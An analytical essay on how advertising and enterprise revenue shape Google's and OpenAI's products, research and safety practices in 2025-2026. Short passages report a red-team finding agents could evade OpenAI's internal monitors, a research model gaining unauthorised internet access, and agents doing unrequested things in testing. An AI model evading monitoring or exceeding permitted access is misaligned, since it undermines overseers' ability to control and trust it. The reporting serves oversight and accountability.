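Alphabet reported that its models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for outside software, more than four times as many as a year earlier. A quarter at that rate would bring in about $2.1 billion if the average price were 50 cents per million tokens, or about $8.5 billion if it were $2. Without knowing the prices customers actually pay, outsiders can't tell which estimate is closer or compare Google's model sales with Anthropic's.

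### Ads beside AI answers

Google Search gives AI answers in two forms. AI Overviews are short summaries above the ordinary results, and AI Mode is a separate screen where people can ask follow-up questions. Google sells ads in both.

In October 2025 Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said that AI Overviews earned money at about the same rate as ordinary searches, according to VectorShift's summary of that month's call with investors. But on 28 October 2026 he said that the growth of AI Mode had slowed Search revenue because of "the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode" (Ehsan, 2026, *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search*). Search revenue was almost the same as in the previous quarter and $1.5 billion less than analysts had expected.

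If the number of searches grows by 20% and a tenth of all searches are in a format that earns 40% less per search, revenue grows by about 15%. Whether Google has lost anything depends on what people would have done otherwise. AI Mode adds income, even at the lower rate, if it attracts questions that nobody would have typed into a search box, but if one long question replaces three ordinary searches, Google loses more than 40% of what those searches would have earned. Questions in AI Mode are on average three times as long as traditional searches, but Alphabet hasn't said how many searches each one replaces.

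*Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the day after the news, their worst fall since they began trading in 2004. AI Mode was only one of several disappointments. Schindler named currency movements as the largest cause of the slowdown, and Alphabet had also spent more cash than it brought in.

*Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026) relays a New York Times report that search advertising had fallen below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. Its share fell because Cloud grew. If Cloud revenue had stayed the same as a year earlier, Search would have supplied about 57% of Alphabet's revenue, slightly more than in 2025. The Times's interviews with advertisers are better evidence of trouble. One marketer had cut a client's monthly spending on search ads from $2,000 to $500 because AI answers took up so much of the page.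 However, Rijo reports that across all advertisers, paid clicks rose 8% and the average price of a click rose 4%.

Google responded by selling more ads in AI Mode. It extended them to ten more countries and, in the United States, introduced ads for conversations that run over several questions. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, described the company's approach as building the experience first, "followed by monetization". OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT, but Google was replacing a page that already earned money. Google accepted lower income per question because people might otherwise have asked ChatGPT, so competition explains AI Mode better than advertising revenue does.

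### What an AI answer costs at search scale

Google said in 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year. At that volume, an extra tenth of a cent per search would add $5 billion to its annual costs, so small cost differences between models matter a great deal.

The illustrative calculation below uses invented costs for a small model and a large one, and assumes that each reads 5,000 tokens of web pages and writes 300 tokens per answer.

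| | Cost per million tokens read and written | Cost of one answer | Cost of 5 trillion answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fast model | $0.10 and $0.40 | 0.062 cents | $3.1 billion |
| Large model | $2 and $10 | 1.3 cents | $65 billion |

At its autumn 2026 pace, Search would bring in about $253 billion a year, or roughly five cents per search. The small model would cost about 1% of that and the large one about a quarter. Google's actual costs are lower because many searches get no AI answer and it can store answers to common questions. The five-cent figure is a little too high because the revenue includes ads on other Google products and the number of searches has grown since 2025.

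Free chatbot users also cost money, but OpenAI and Anthropic can limit how many messages they send. Google can't sensibly ration searches, so it has to use a cheaper model, show fewer AI answers or make each answer cheaper to produce. Pichai told investors in February 2026 that Google had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% during 2025.

### How Google's products shaped its research

Until 2023 Alphabet had two leading AI groups. Google Brain worked inside Google's research division in California, while DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, had more independence. Pichai merged them in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge. The combined group, Google DeepMind, had to build one family of models for all of Google's products. In October 2024 it took over the team that makes the Gemini app. Since then,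 the people who decide what to research have worked in the same organisation as people who ship products, and both answer to Pichai.

The clearest effect is on fast, cheap models. In December 2025 Google made Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model built for speed, the default in AI Mode. In October 2026 it removed Flash and Pro from free accounts in the Gemini app, leaving only the still cheaper Flash-Lite, and reserved Gemini 4 Argon for paying consumers. Rijo notes that Google gave no reason for the October change. The arithmetic above may explain it. Such models are also useful outside Search. When Google introduced the first Flash model in 2024, it pointed to developers who wanted faster and cheaper answers, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell small models too.

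Google also designed AI Overviews, its AI answers in Search, around web pages. The ordinary ranking system finds relevant pages, and the model is meant to write only what those pages support. Within days of the American launch in May 2024, an Overview advised people to put glue on pizza, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. Google then limited the use of jokes and forum posts in Overviews, and showed fewer Overviews for questions where they had been unhelpful. Linking to sources also helps Google commercially, because it keeps Search useful to the websites whose pages Google needs and whose owners often advertise. Since 2024, Google has sold the same method to developers, charging them for each answer that draws on its search results.

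Multimodal models, which handle images, sound and video as well as text, suit Google because it can connect them to its search engine, video site and phone cameras. Google trained the first Gemini, released in December 2023, on all four types of data from the start rather than joining separate models together. People had been searching with their cameras through Google Lens since 2017, so demand for visual search predated Gemini. Ehsan reports that by October 2026 Google was handling more than 50 billion visual searches a month, and that a fifth of AI Mode searches used voice, images or documents.

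These abilities also attract users. According to Cohen and colleagues, downloads of the Gemini app rose 373% after Google released its image model Nano Banana in August 2025. The increase gave Google a reason to do more work on images, but it came too late to explain why Google built multimodal models.

Google's TPU chips are the best example of a product need leading to research. In 2013 Google's engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres to run the speech recognition on ordinary processors. Google designed the TPU to do the same arithmetic with less power, and was using it in its data centres by 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Revenue from selling TPUs can't have been the original motive, because Google kept them to itself until 2018. A lab without a search engine would have had little reason or money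 to design a chip that early.

### Repeat visits and young users

Google measures success partly by how often people return. In April 2026, Pichai told investors on the *Q1 2026 earnings call* that people loved the AI features and were "coming back to Search more" (Pichai, 2026). In October he said that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years.

More searches don't necessarily mean that people prefer AI answers. A person who rephrases a question because the first answer was poor adds to the number of searches. Google offers no setting to turn off AI Overviews or AI Mode, as Rijo points out, so people who dislike them still count as users. *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) describes a study of more than 1,000 users that found that Google was sending fewer clicks to websites and that people disliked AI Mode.

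Google earns money from search ads when people leave for a shop, as OpenAI does from most ChatGPT ads. Ads in longer conversations could weaken the incentive to send people to shops, but AI Mode still earned less than ordinary search in autumn 2026, so Google had little to gain from moving shoppers into longer chats.

The question is more serious for children, many of whom already have Google accounts through school or their parents' phones. In 2021 Google stopped advertisers from targeting people under 18 by age, gender or interests. In 2025 it began estimating which American users were minors from signs such as their searches and the YouTube videos they watched. The same year it opened Gemini to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts, with stricter filters and an option for parents to turn it off. Google accepts younger users than OpenAI does, and Anthropic limits Claude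 to adults.

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media for families, rated the versions of Gemini for children and teenagers "high risk" in September 2025. It judged that Google had added safety features to the adult product instead of designing one for children. Google disagreed and pointed to its policies for minors. Google has a commercial reason to admit children even though they spend little now, because those who learn to use Gemini could remain customers for decades.

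In 2024 Google licensed technology from Character.AI, whose chatbot let people talk to invented characters, and rehired the company's founders. Families who blamed Character.AI for harm to their children, including suicides, later sued both companies. Google had not run the chatbot, but its money and well-known name made it worth suing. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

### What mistakes cost a large company

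A bad answer can cost Google far more than it earns from the user who received it. In February 2023 an advertisement for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, contained a factual error about a space telescope. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day, partly because investors were also worried about Microsoft's new chatbot. A year later Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Pichai called the results "completely unacceptable", and Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people for about six months.

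Both mistakes were embarrassing and easy to see, which gives Google a strong reason to prevent offensive pictures and false answers in public demonstrations. Google has a much weaker reason to look for dangers that users can't see, such as a model that behaves well only during testing.

Regulators have mostly punished Google for how it distributes its products. In 2026, Alphabet paid $5.2 billion for an old fine that the European Commission had imposed because Google made Android phone makers install Search and Chrome. It also set aside $1.0 billion for two fines under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which Google appealed in October, according to Rijo. At its current rate of profit, Alphabet earns the amount of the Android fine in about 12 days and that of the other two together in a little over two days.

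American courts have affected Gemini more directly. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in search, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. During the hearings on remedies, a Google executive testified that the company had begun paying Samsung to install Gemini on its phones. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome and let it keep paying for placement on phones, but he barred exclusive deals for Search, Chrome and the Gemini app and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors.

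These rulings protect competition but don't require Google to test Gemini more carefully. They may add to the pressure to release models quickly by making it easier for other chatbots to reach people. Cohen and colleagues also ask whether antitrust law allows a company to use profits from one market to give away a product in another when its competitors have to charge for it.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

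On 25 March 2025 Google released a leading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, before publishing the safety information it had promised. In Seoul in May 2024, it had signed international commitments under which AI companies agreed to be open about how they assess severe risks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card at release, which is Google's name for what other labs call a system card. Google called the release experimental, but within days it opened the model to free users of the app.

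A short model card followed about three weeks later. It contained little about dangerous capabilities and no mention of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for detecting them. At the end of April, Google published a longer version that included results on dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks.

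The delay meant that millions of people could use the model before outsiders could read the test results, though it doesn't prove that Google skipped the tests. Competition is a better explanation for the delay than advertising, since Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to the top of a popular ranking of models and OpenAI was releasing new models every few weeks. Advertising explains it poorly because the Gemini app carried no ads and the model added little to Google's income that spring. OpenAI, which has different sources of revenue, had a similar lapse that April when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.

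Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, which it released in November 2025 with a model card and a separate report on severe risks. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish such information by the time they release a new frontier model, so a delay like the earlier one could now break the law. Rijo reports that in October 2026 Google first gave Gemini 4 Carbon, its strongest model, only to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders. This postponed sales of the model, although Anthropic had already limited access to its Mythos models in a similar way.

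### Who decides what safety research gets

Google can fund research that has no customers. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took years to build, and the company gave away its predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Hassabis and John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. A team that studies how future models might deceive their makers can also work for years without having to find a buyer for its results.

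Alphabet spent $7.7 billion on shared AI research from July to September 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. It doesn't disclose how much of that went to safety. If safety's share were 2%, to take an illustrative figure, it would be $154 million, or about 0.4% of the company's operating profit. Alphabet could afford several times as much without investors noticing, so the amount depends on what its managers want and hardly at all on next quarter's ad sales.

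That also makes the research dependent on those managers. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had added layers of approval and a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic. Current and former staff told the newspaper that it had become harder to publish work that made Gemini look worse than its competitors. DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year. Such rules can prevent safety researchers from warning anyone outside the company, even while Google continues to pay them.

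Advertising income also gives less protection than it used to. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other equipment in the third quarter of 2026, and its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was minus $9.1 billion. Durán reported that Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, had warned in April that depreciation and energy costs would keep reducing profits. Alphabet has promised to buy $924.4 billion of chips, power and other goods and services in the coming years, which is slightly more than Anthropic's commitments, but Alphabet has far more income to pay for its purchases. A company under this pressure will look for savings, and work that neither sells products nor satisfies a regulator is easy to cut.

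Alphabet itself gives investors a reason not to cut safety work. According to Rijo, the company warned in its October filing that its AI agents had sometimes done things in testing that nobody had asked for. Google plans to let such agents make bookings and purchases inside Search, where a mistake would affect the customers its business depends on. This should encourage work on agents' reliability, but it does less for research on more distant dangers.

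### How often the models guess

If Google's reputation for accurate search results made it careful, its models should decline questions they can't answer correctly rather than guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The rates below are the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly that it guessed at. They come from the firm's reports *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

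| Model | Company | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

Google's models did far better, but the rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses at half of the rest is wrong 5% of the time. One that knows 40% and guesses at 11% of the rest is wrong 6.6% of the time, despite its much lower guessing rate. Artificial Analysis also used different settings, running Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort.

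Google's earlier results are the best reason not to credit its business model for the 4% rate. In November 2025 the same firm found that Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 88% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, one of the worst results among leading models. Google had the same search engine and advertisers then, so the drop from 88% to 4% within a year must have come mostly from how Google trained the models, or from a decision to reward them for declining to answer. The figures are also weak evidence of what most people see in Search, because Google offers Argon to consumers only on paid plans.

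Anthropic's 50% is some evidence against the view that selling to businesses produces reliable models. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most coding and office work, and a bank or law firm has good reason to want a model that indicates when it lacks an answer. Anthropic could reply that AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall without help, while its customers' agents look facts up and run tests. An agent that tries something uncertain and checks the result may be more useful than one that gives up. This defence is stronger for code, where tests can expose mistakes, than for a legal memo, where an employee has to catch an invented detail. Companies that buy AI to save their employees' time may not be checking for such errors.

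## OpenAI's turn to business customers in 2026

OpenAI's main source of revenue changed within a year, while Sam Altman remained its chief executive. The change is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of whether the source of revenue affects what a lab does. If it does, OpenAI's products, research and safety work should have moved towards what businesses pay for, and work that mattered mainly to consumers should have shrunk.

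In late 2024 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told Bloomberg that consumer subscriptions brought in about 75% of revenue. By the start of 2026 the split was about 60% consumer and 40% business. The two were roughly even by mid-year, ahead of a December target, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Offers AI For Chip Design, Touts Cost Advantage Over Open-Source*. On 14 August Friar told shareholders that business revenue had passed consumer revenue, according to a person at the meeting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said publicly on 4 November that businesses supplied more than half of revenue, 吕 (2026) reports in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*.

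Reports disagree about July, when one part of OpenAI's revenue grew by 32% and another figure, 20%, has sometimes passed for consumer growth. CNBC covered Friar's explanation at a Goldman Sachs conference in September. According to 杨, in *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*, which relays CNBC's report, the 20% was growth in the whole company's run rate from June to July, and the 32% was growth in the business side. Reuters gives the same account. Consumer revenue must therefore have grown much more slowly. If the two sides were equal in June, consumer growth c follows from:

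0.5 × 32% + 0.5 × c = 20%

This gives 8%. At those rates, the business share would have risen from 50% to 55% in a single month.

GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) reports that business sales doubled between the second and third quarters, which is hard to reconcile with earlier figures. If businesses supplied half of the third quarter's $10 billion, their second-quarter sales would have been $2.5 billion, or 37% of revenue, which is less than their share in January. The doubling more likely describes the run rate at the start and end of the quarter, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Mills's sources also gave the $70 billion run rate that others later cut to $50 billion because of gross accounting, so the change of accounting method may have inflated the doubling too.

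OpenAI's turn to business customers in 2026 sped up a change that was already under way. The consumer share fell by 15 percentage points between late 2024 and January 2026, about one point a month, before OpenAI announced any change of direction. It then fell by ten points in six months.

### What prompted the turn

On 1 December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. The memo was about defending the consumer product, although people often treat it as the start of the move to business customers. Google had released Gemini 3 the month before, and Altman wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and more personal, according to the Associated Press (2025), which drew on The Wall Street Journal. To free staff for that work, OpenAI delayed advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push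 as Rivals Move In* (2025) adds that the memo delayed work on autonomous agents, the kind of product that would bring in business revenue seven months later.

In a January blog post, Friar named health, science and enterprise as the areas of greatest opportunity for 2026, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI’s 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise*. These were priorities, and no deals had closed yet.

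Anthropic's sales did more to change OpenAI's plans. Ramp, which handles other firms' spending, can see which AI tools its customers buy. Among those buying AI tools for the first time, OpenAI led Anthropic 60 to 40 in early December. The split was even some weeks later, and by March Anthropic was taking more than 73%, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip*. Ramp's customers aren't a sample of all businesses, and first purchases are a small part of total spending, but the figures do show where new customers were going, which a company needs to know when planning its next year.

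Free users were another reason for OpenAI to seek business customers. Axios noted that OpenAI was losing money on consumers because it subsidized the tokens they used. Chips were also scarce, so every free answer took computing power that a paying customer could have used.

In mid-March Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI could not miss its moment because of "side quests". The company would concentrate on coding tools and business customers. Simo called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026), which cites the Journal's reporting. Current and former employees complained that OpenAI had been running too many projects at once and moving computing power between teams at short notice. Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*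 reports that Simo also told staff the company was acting as if this were a code red. This was OpenAI's second emergency in four months, prompted by Anthropic's coding agents after Google's chatbot had prompted the first.

At the time of that meeting, consumers still supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI was pursuing business revenue that it hoped to earn and feared losing to a rival, so competition and revenue are hard to separate as motives.

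### What OpenAI cut and what it kept

| Consumer project | What happened | Reported reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos | OpenAI announced its closure on 24 March 2026 | Heavy use of computing power, fewer downloads, copyright and deepfake risks |
| Video in ChatGPT | Dropped in the same week, days after reports that OpenAI would add it | Computing power |
| Purchases inside ChatGPT | Replaced in March by browsing for products | Part of the retreat from consumer projects |
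| Adult content | Shelved indefinitely in March | Legal risk, unsafe outputs, little expected income |
| Atlas, a web browser | Closed on 9 August, with its agent moved into the ChatGPT desktop app | Too many separate products |
| A device designed with Jony Ive | Kept, but not due to ship before February 2027 | None given for the date |
| Advertising | Delayed in December, tested from February, then expanded to 89 countries | Income from free users |

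Sora was the most visible product that OpenAI closed. After its launch in September 2025, it reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but its downloads had dropped by 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The closure also ended a deal under which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters and invested $1 billion in OpenAI, though no money had changed hands. Giving up that investment suggests that OpenAI valued the computing power Sora used highly or expected the app to keep losing money.

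But a purely consumer company might have closed Sora too. It was expensive, its audience was shrinking, and it exposed OpenAI to complaints from the estates of dead celebrities. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) points out that the closure removed a category of copyright and safety risk before a possible share sale. Similarly, some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation to offer adult content with "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Engineers had also found that models trained on sexual material sometimes described illegal acts, and that these descriptions were difficult to filter out.

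OpenAI cut consumer projects that were failing, costly or legally risky. It kept ChatGPT, which still had far more users than its other products, and expanded its advertising. Closing a profitable and popular consumer product to serve businesses would have been much stronger evidence that business revenue had become the main influence on its decisions.

OpenAI launched the Atlas browser in October 2025 to compete with Google's Chrome. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reports that its ability to carry out tasks on websites moved into a new desktop "super app", so consumers lost a browser but workers gained another tool for their agents. OpenAI was copying an arrangement that had worked for Anthropic, which already had a desktop app that combined its chatbot, Claude Code and an agent for office work.

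Outsiders can tell where some of Sora's staff went, but little about where its computing power went. Sora's researchers moved to world simulation, teaching models how physical objects behave in order to help robots. This is long-term research with few business customers so far. The Next Web reports that other resources went to robotics and autonomous software agents. In February OpenAI had hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of the open-source agent OpenClaw. OpenAI doesn't publish how many chips each team gets, so nobody outside the company can say how much of Sora's computing power went to coding.

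### Codex, ChatGPT Work and cheaper tokens

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent and its main competitor to Claude Code. It had more than two million weekly users in March 2026, about four times as many as in January, according to Quartz. By 9 July it had more than five million, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). In September Friar put the number at 25 million users, but Reuters doesn't say whether that meant weekly users, so it may not be comparable with the earlier figures.

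Codex was already growing quickly before Simo's meeting. Simo defended the new plan by writing that a company should double down on a bet when it starts to work. Codex's success seems to have attracted the investment, which then helped it grow further.

OpenAI put Codex's technology into ChatGPT Work, which it launched on 9 July. A user gives the agent a goal, such as preparing a budget presentation, and it breaks the goal into steps, gathers material from the user's apps and files, and produces the finished slides or spreadsheets. It can work on one project for hours. OpenAI sells it through the same app that consumers use. This gives OpenAI an advantage that Anthropic lacked, because many employees already knew ChatGPT before their employers bought anything.

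The strategy took time to show in OpenAI's revenue, which grew by only 18% between the first and second quarters, from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion. Anthropic's rose by more than 50%, to $11.6 billion, according to *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026), the source for both companies' figures. Anthropic's later prospectus puts its second-quarter growth much higher. OpenAI's growth picked up in July, and Friar told staff that the company had added more annualized revenue that month than in the whole second quarter. Friar and Bret Taylor, the chair of the board, credited the GPT-5.6 models, ChatGPT Work and Codex, according to *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话：7月一个月顶过整个二季度* (赵).

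OpenAI also planned to compete on price. Taylor told the meeting that heavy users of Claude Code eventually face large bills and start to look for alternatives. Friar told shareholders that business customers had moved on from "tokenmaxxing", or letting staff run up AI bills with little to show for them, and now watched what they got for their money. OpenAI said its newest model was 54% more efficient at coding tasks, and it began experimenting with charging for results instead of use.

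It also cut the price of Luna, its lower-cost model, by 80%. Use then rose about tenfold, with the price cut as one of the causes. Ten times the use at a fifth of the price doubles the revenue from the model, but OpenAI also has to serve ten times as many tokens. Let the old price be 1 and the cost of serving the same amount of text be k. The cut raises what OpenAI has left after serving costs only if:

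10 × (0.2 − k) > 1 − k

This holds when k is less than about 0.11, meaning that serving Luna costs less than 11% of its old price. If it cost 15%, OpenAI would have doubled its revenue from the model but made about 40% less profit on it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the cost. It may also accept a lower margin for a while to win developers from Anthropic and from Chinese models that anyone can download. Friar said Luna was cheaper than GLM 5.3, one of those Chinese models, when customers ran GLM through a cloud provider.

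Forlini cites The Information's report that price cuts had made OpenAI's models among the most affordable and that software engineers had started using them more. Anthropic responded with its own discounts. By autumn the two labs were selling similar agents to the same customers and competing on the cost of each finished task.

### Safety work after the turn

At the March meeting where OpenAI told employees about Sora, it also moved oversight of safety from Altman to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and put Brockman in charge of security. Axios, citing The Information, reports that this let Altman concentrate on raising money and securing data centres. The change had a commercial motive, but it could either help or harm safety. Chen was closer than Altman to the training of new models and could act sooner on a warning. But he was also responsible for improving those models and had been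 helping to decide which projects to cut, so he now had to weigh a safety team's request for chips against everyone else's.

The most substantial changes concern OpenAI's own agents. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat the software that monitors agents inside OpenAI. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and found that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began. The same month, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitored every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as well as those models' evaluations.

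More capable models explain OpenAI's monitoring of its training runs better than business revenue does. An agent that works for hours with access to a company's computers can do damage that a chatbot can't. A bank that buys Codex can't see the training runs and doesn't pay for monitoring them. But OpenAI was building such agents partly to sell them, so the business market indirectly helped create the danger that the monitoring addresses.

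OpenAI took its other measures that autumn in response to incidents. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now had no live internet access and that a central system could now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

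Judging by the dates, the incident was probably the trigger, but legal pressure was also growing. The Federal Trade Commission had sent OpenAI its subpoena on 14 October, and a company preparing to sell shares wants to show investors that it has such problems under control. The second pause came at the end of OpenAI's best quarter for business sales, while it was trying to catch up with Anthropic. This is some evidence that OpenAI would accept a delay in research despite commercial pressure, although it could keep selling its existing models during the pause.

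### The October Model Spec

Any influence of business customers on how OpenAI wants its models to behave would most likely appear in the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the post introducing the change, explains that models should serve what people value, within firm limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. They should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style.

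A company that hands work to an agent wants it to follow instructions without doing damage. If an employee asks for the sales figures from March, an agent that returns April's is useless, and one that deletes files to save space is worse. The timing also fits the revenue explanation, because the new version appeared about eleven weeks after Friar told shareholders that business revenue had moved ahead.

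But OpenAI had put instructions at the centre of the Model Spec from its first version in May 2024, when consumers supplied most of its revenue. That version already ranked the company's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. OpenAI says it made the 2026 rewrite because more capable models need judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Such gaps are common when an agent works on a six-hour job, because nobody can foresee every missing file or contradictory request, and rare when a chatbot answers one question at a time. The autumn's incidents are a third possible cause of the rewrite, since a model that gets onto the internet against its makers' wishes has failed at faithfulness.

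Anthropic had made a similar change in January 2026, when it rewrote the constitution it uses to train Claude so that the document explained its reasons and relied less on fixed rules. Anthropic already sold mainly to businesses, so the resemblance could reflect the influence of business customers, but it could also reflect what capable agents need. A better test would be a conflict between the paying customer and the person using the model. For example, a company's customer service agent might have to choose between closing a complaint cheaply and telling a customer about a refund. A Model Spec written for business revenue would favour the company. A document that ranks honesty among its main values gives some protection against that, but how much depends on how OpenAI trains and tests its models.

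### Whether work on users' wellbeing shrank

OpenAI's work on emotional reliance is a test of the revenue explanation. Consumers' share of revenue fell throughout 2026, so if OpenAI funded safety in proportion to revenue, its wellbeing work should have weakened.

Its published work doesn't show this. After the March change of direction, OpenAI kept adding safeguards, including the summaries that help ChatGPT notice risks over time, and its policy kept ads out of conversations with emotionally vulnerable people. When it shelved adult content, it told the Financial Times that it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, which would have no obvious business customer. The research plan may also have been a convenient reason for a decision that investors wanted anyway.

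OpenAI doesn't publish how many people work on wellbeing or how much computing power they get, so the effort behind these announcements could have shrunk without anyone outside the company noticing. Meanwhile, ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users to 1.2 billion in the year to the end of September 2026. If 0.15% of them still showed signs of heightened attachment to it, that group rose from 1.2 million to 1.8 million people a week, and a wellbeing programme that stayed the same size would have had 50% more people to look after.

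OpenAI's consumer revenue was still growing, though it had become a smaller share of the total. Ads gave the company a new reason to keep consumers' trust, and families and state governments were suing it over harm to consumers. Earning more from businesses would not reduce the damages it might owe. OpenAI therefore had several reasons to continue its wellbeing work, so the work's survival provides little evidence about whether the company would keep it up if both the lawsuits and the consumer revenue went away.

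### What one before-and-after comparison can show

Comparing OpenAI at two dates keeps the company and its chief executive constant, which removes two of the usual difficulties in comparing labs. For example, differences between its founders' beliefs and those of Anthropic's founders can't explain why OpenAI built more work tools in July than in the previous autumn. Other changes during those months could still explain it. The models became able to work for hours, the first serious incidents with internal agents took place, and California's law on frontier models came into force.

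Anthropic and Google can serve as a rough control. Anthropic's revenue mix hardly changed in 2026, yet it limited access to its Mythos models because of what they could do. Google first gave Gemini 4 Carbon only to trusted cybersecurity defenders. More capable models are a likelier cause of this caution than customers, since labs whose revenue mix stayed much the same also became more careful with their strongest models. But neither Google nor Anthropic closed a set of consumer products that spring, so the search for business revenue remains a good explanation for OpenAI's cuts, together with a shortage of chips and the wish to sell shares.

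OpenAI changed its plans in March, launched ChatGPT Work in July and reported in August that most of its revenue now came from businesses. That majority was mostly a result of the new direction and can't have caused it. The prospect of business revenue, which Anthropic's sales had made clear, led OpenAI to change direction. A lab can start building products for customers before it has them, so its sources of revenue may lag behind its incentives by several months.

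### Anthropic's new consumers and OpenAI's old ones

Anthropic was moving the other way, toward consumers. At the end of February 2026, in the days after the Pentagon punished the company, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Anthropic said that its paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year. Its subscription revenue was about $0.8 billion in 2025 and about $3.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (the total for the first nine months minus the total for the first half). OpenAI's consumer business brought in about $5 billion in the same quarter.

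The two figures are closer than the apps' sizes suggest, but they don't measure the same thing. Anthropic's subscriptions include seats that employers pay for, and many individual subscribers are programmers who pay $100 a month or more for Claude Code. These programmers are consumers in the sense that they use their own credit cards, but few are likely to be the lonely or distressed people for whom OpenAI had to build its safeguards. Some of the people who downloaded Claude in February may be lonely or distressed, and as that group grows, Anthropic takes on more of the duties that OpenAI had in 2025.

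Some investors think that OpenAI has been too eager to follow Anthropic. Aman Verjee and Jonathan Tower, who run venture capital firms, told Forlini that OpenAI's consumer brand was an advantage, and Tower thought it could lead to higher profit margins. OpenAI added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025, according to Mills, even though business revenue grew faster. The business market has also proved unstable. OpenAI's share of first-time buyers' spending fell from 60% to 27% or less in little more than three months, and in the third quarter it began to win developers back with lower prices. A company that can send the same request to either lab is more likely to leave over a price cut elsewhere than a person with two years of conversations stored in ChatGPT.

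The analyst Benedict Evans doubted in March that the narrower focus would help. Evans (2026) wrote that nobody yet knew what OpenAI's competitive advantage could be. The company's browser, video app and device had all been attempts to find an advantage more durable than a model that rivals can match. By cutting those projects, OpenAI saved computing power but gave up several chances to find one.

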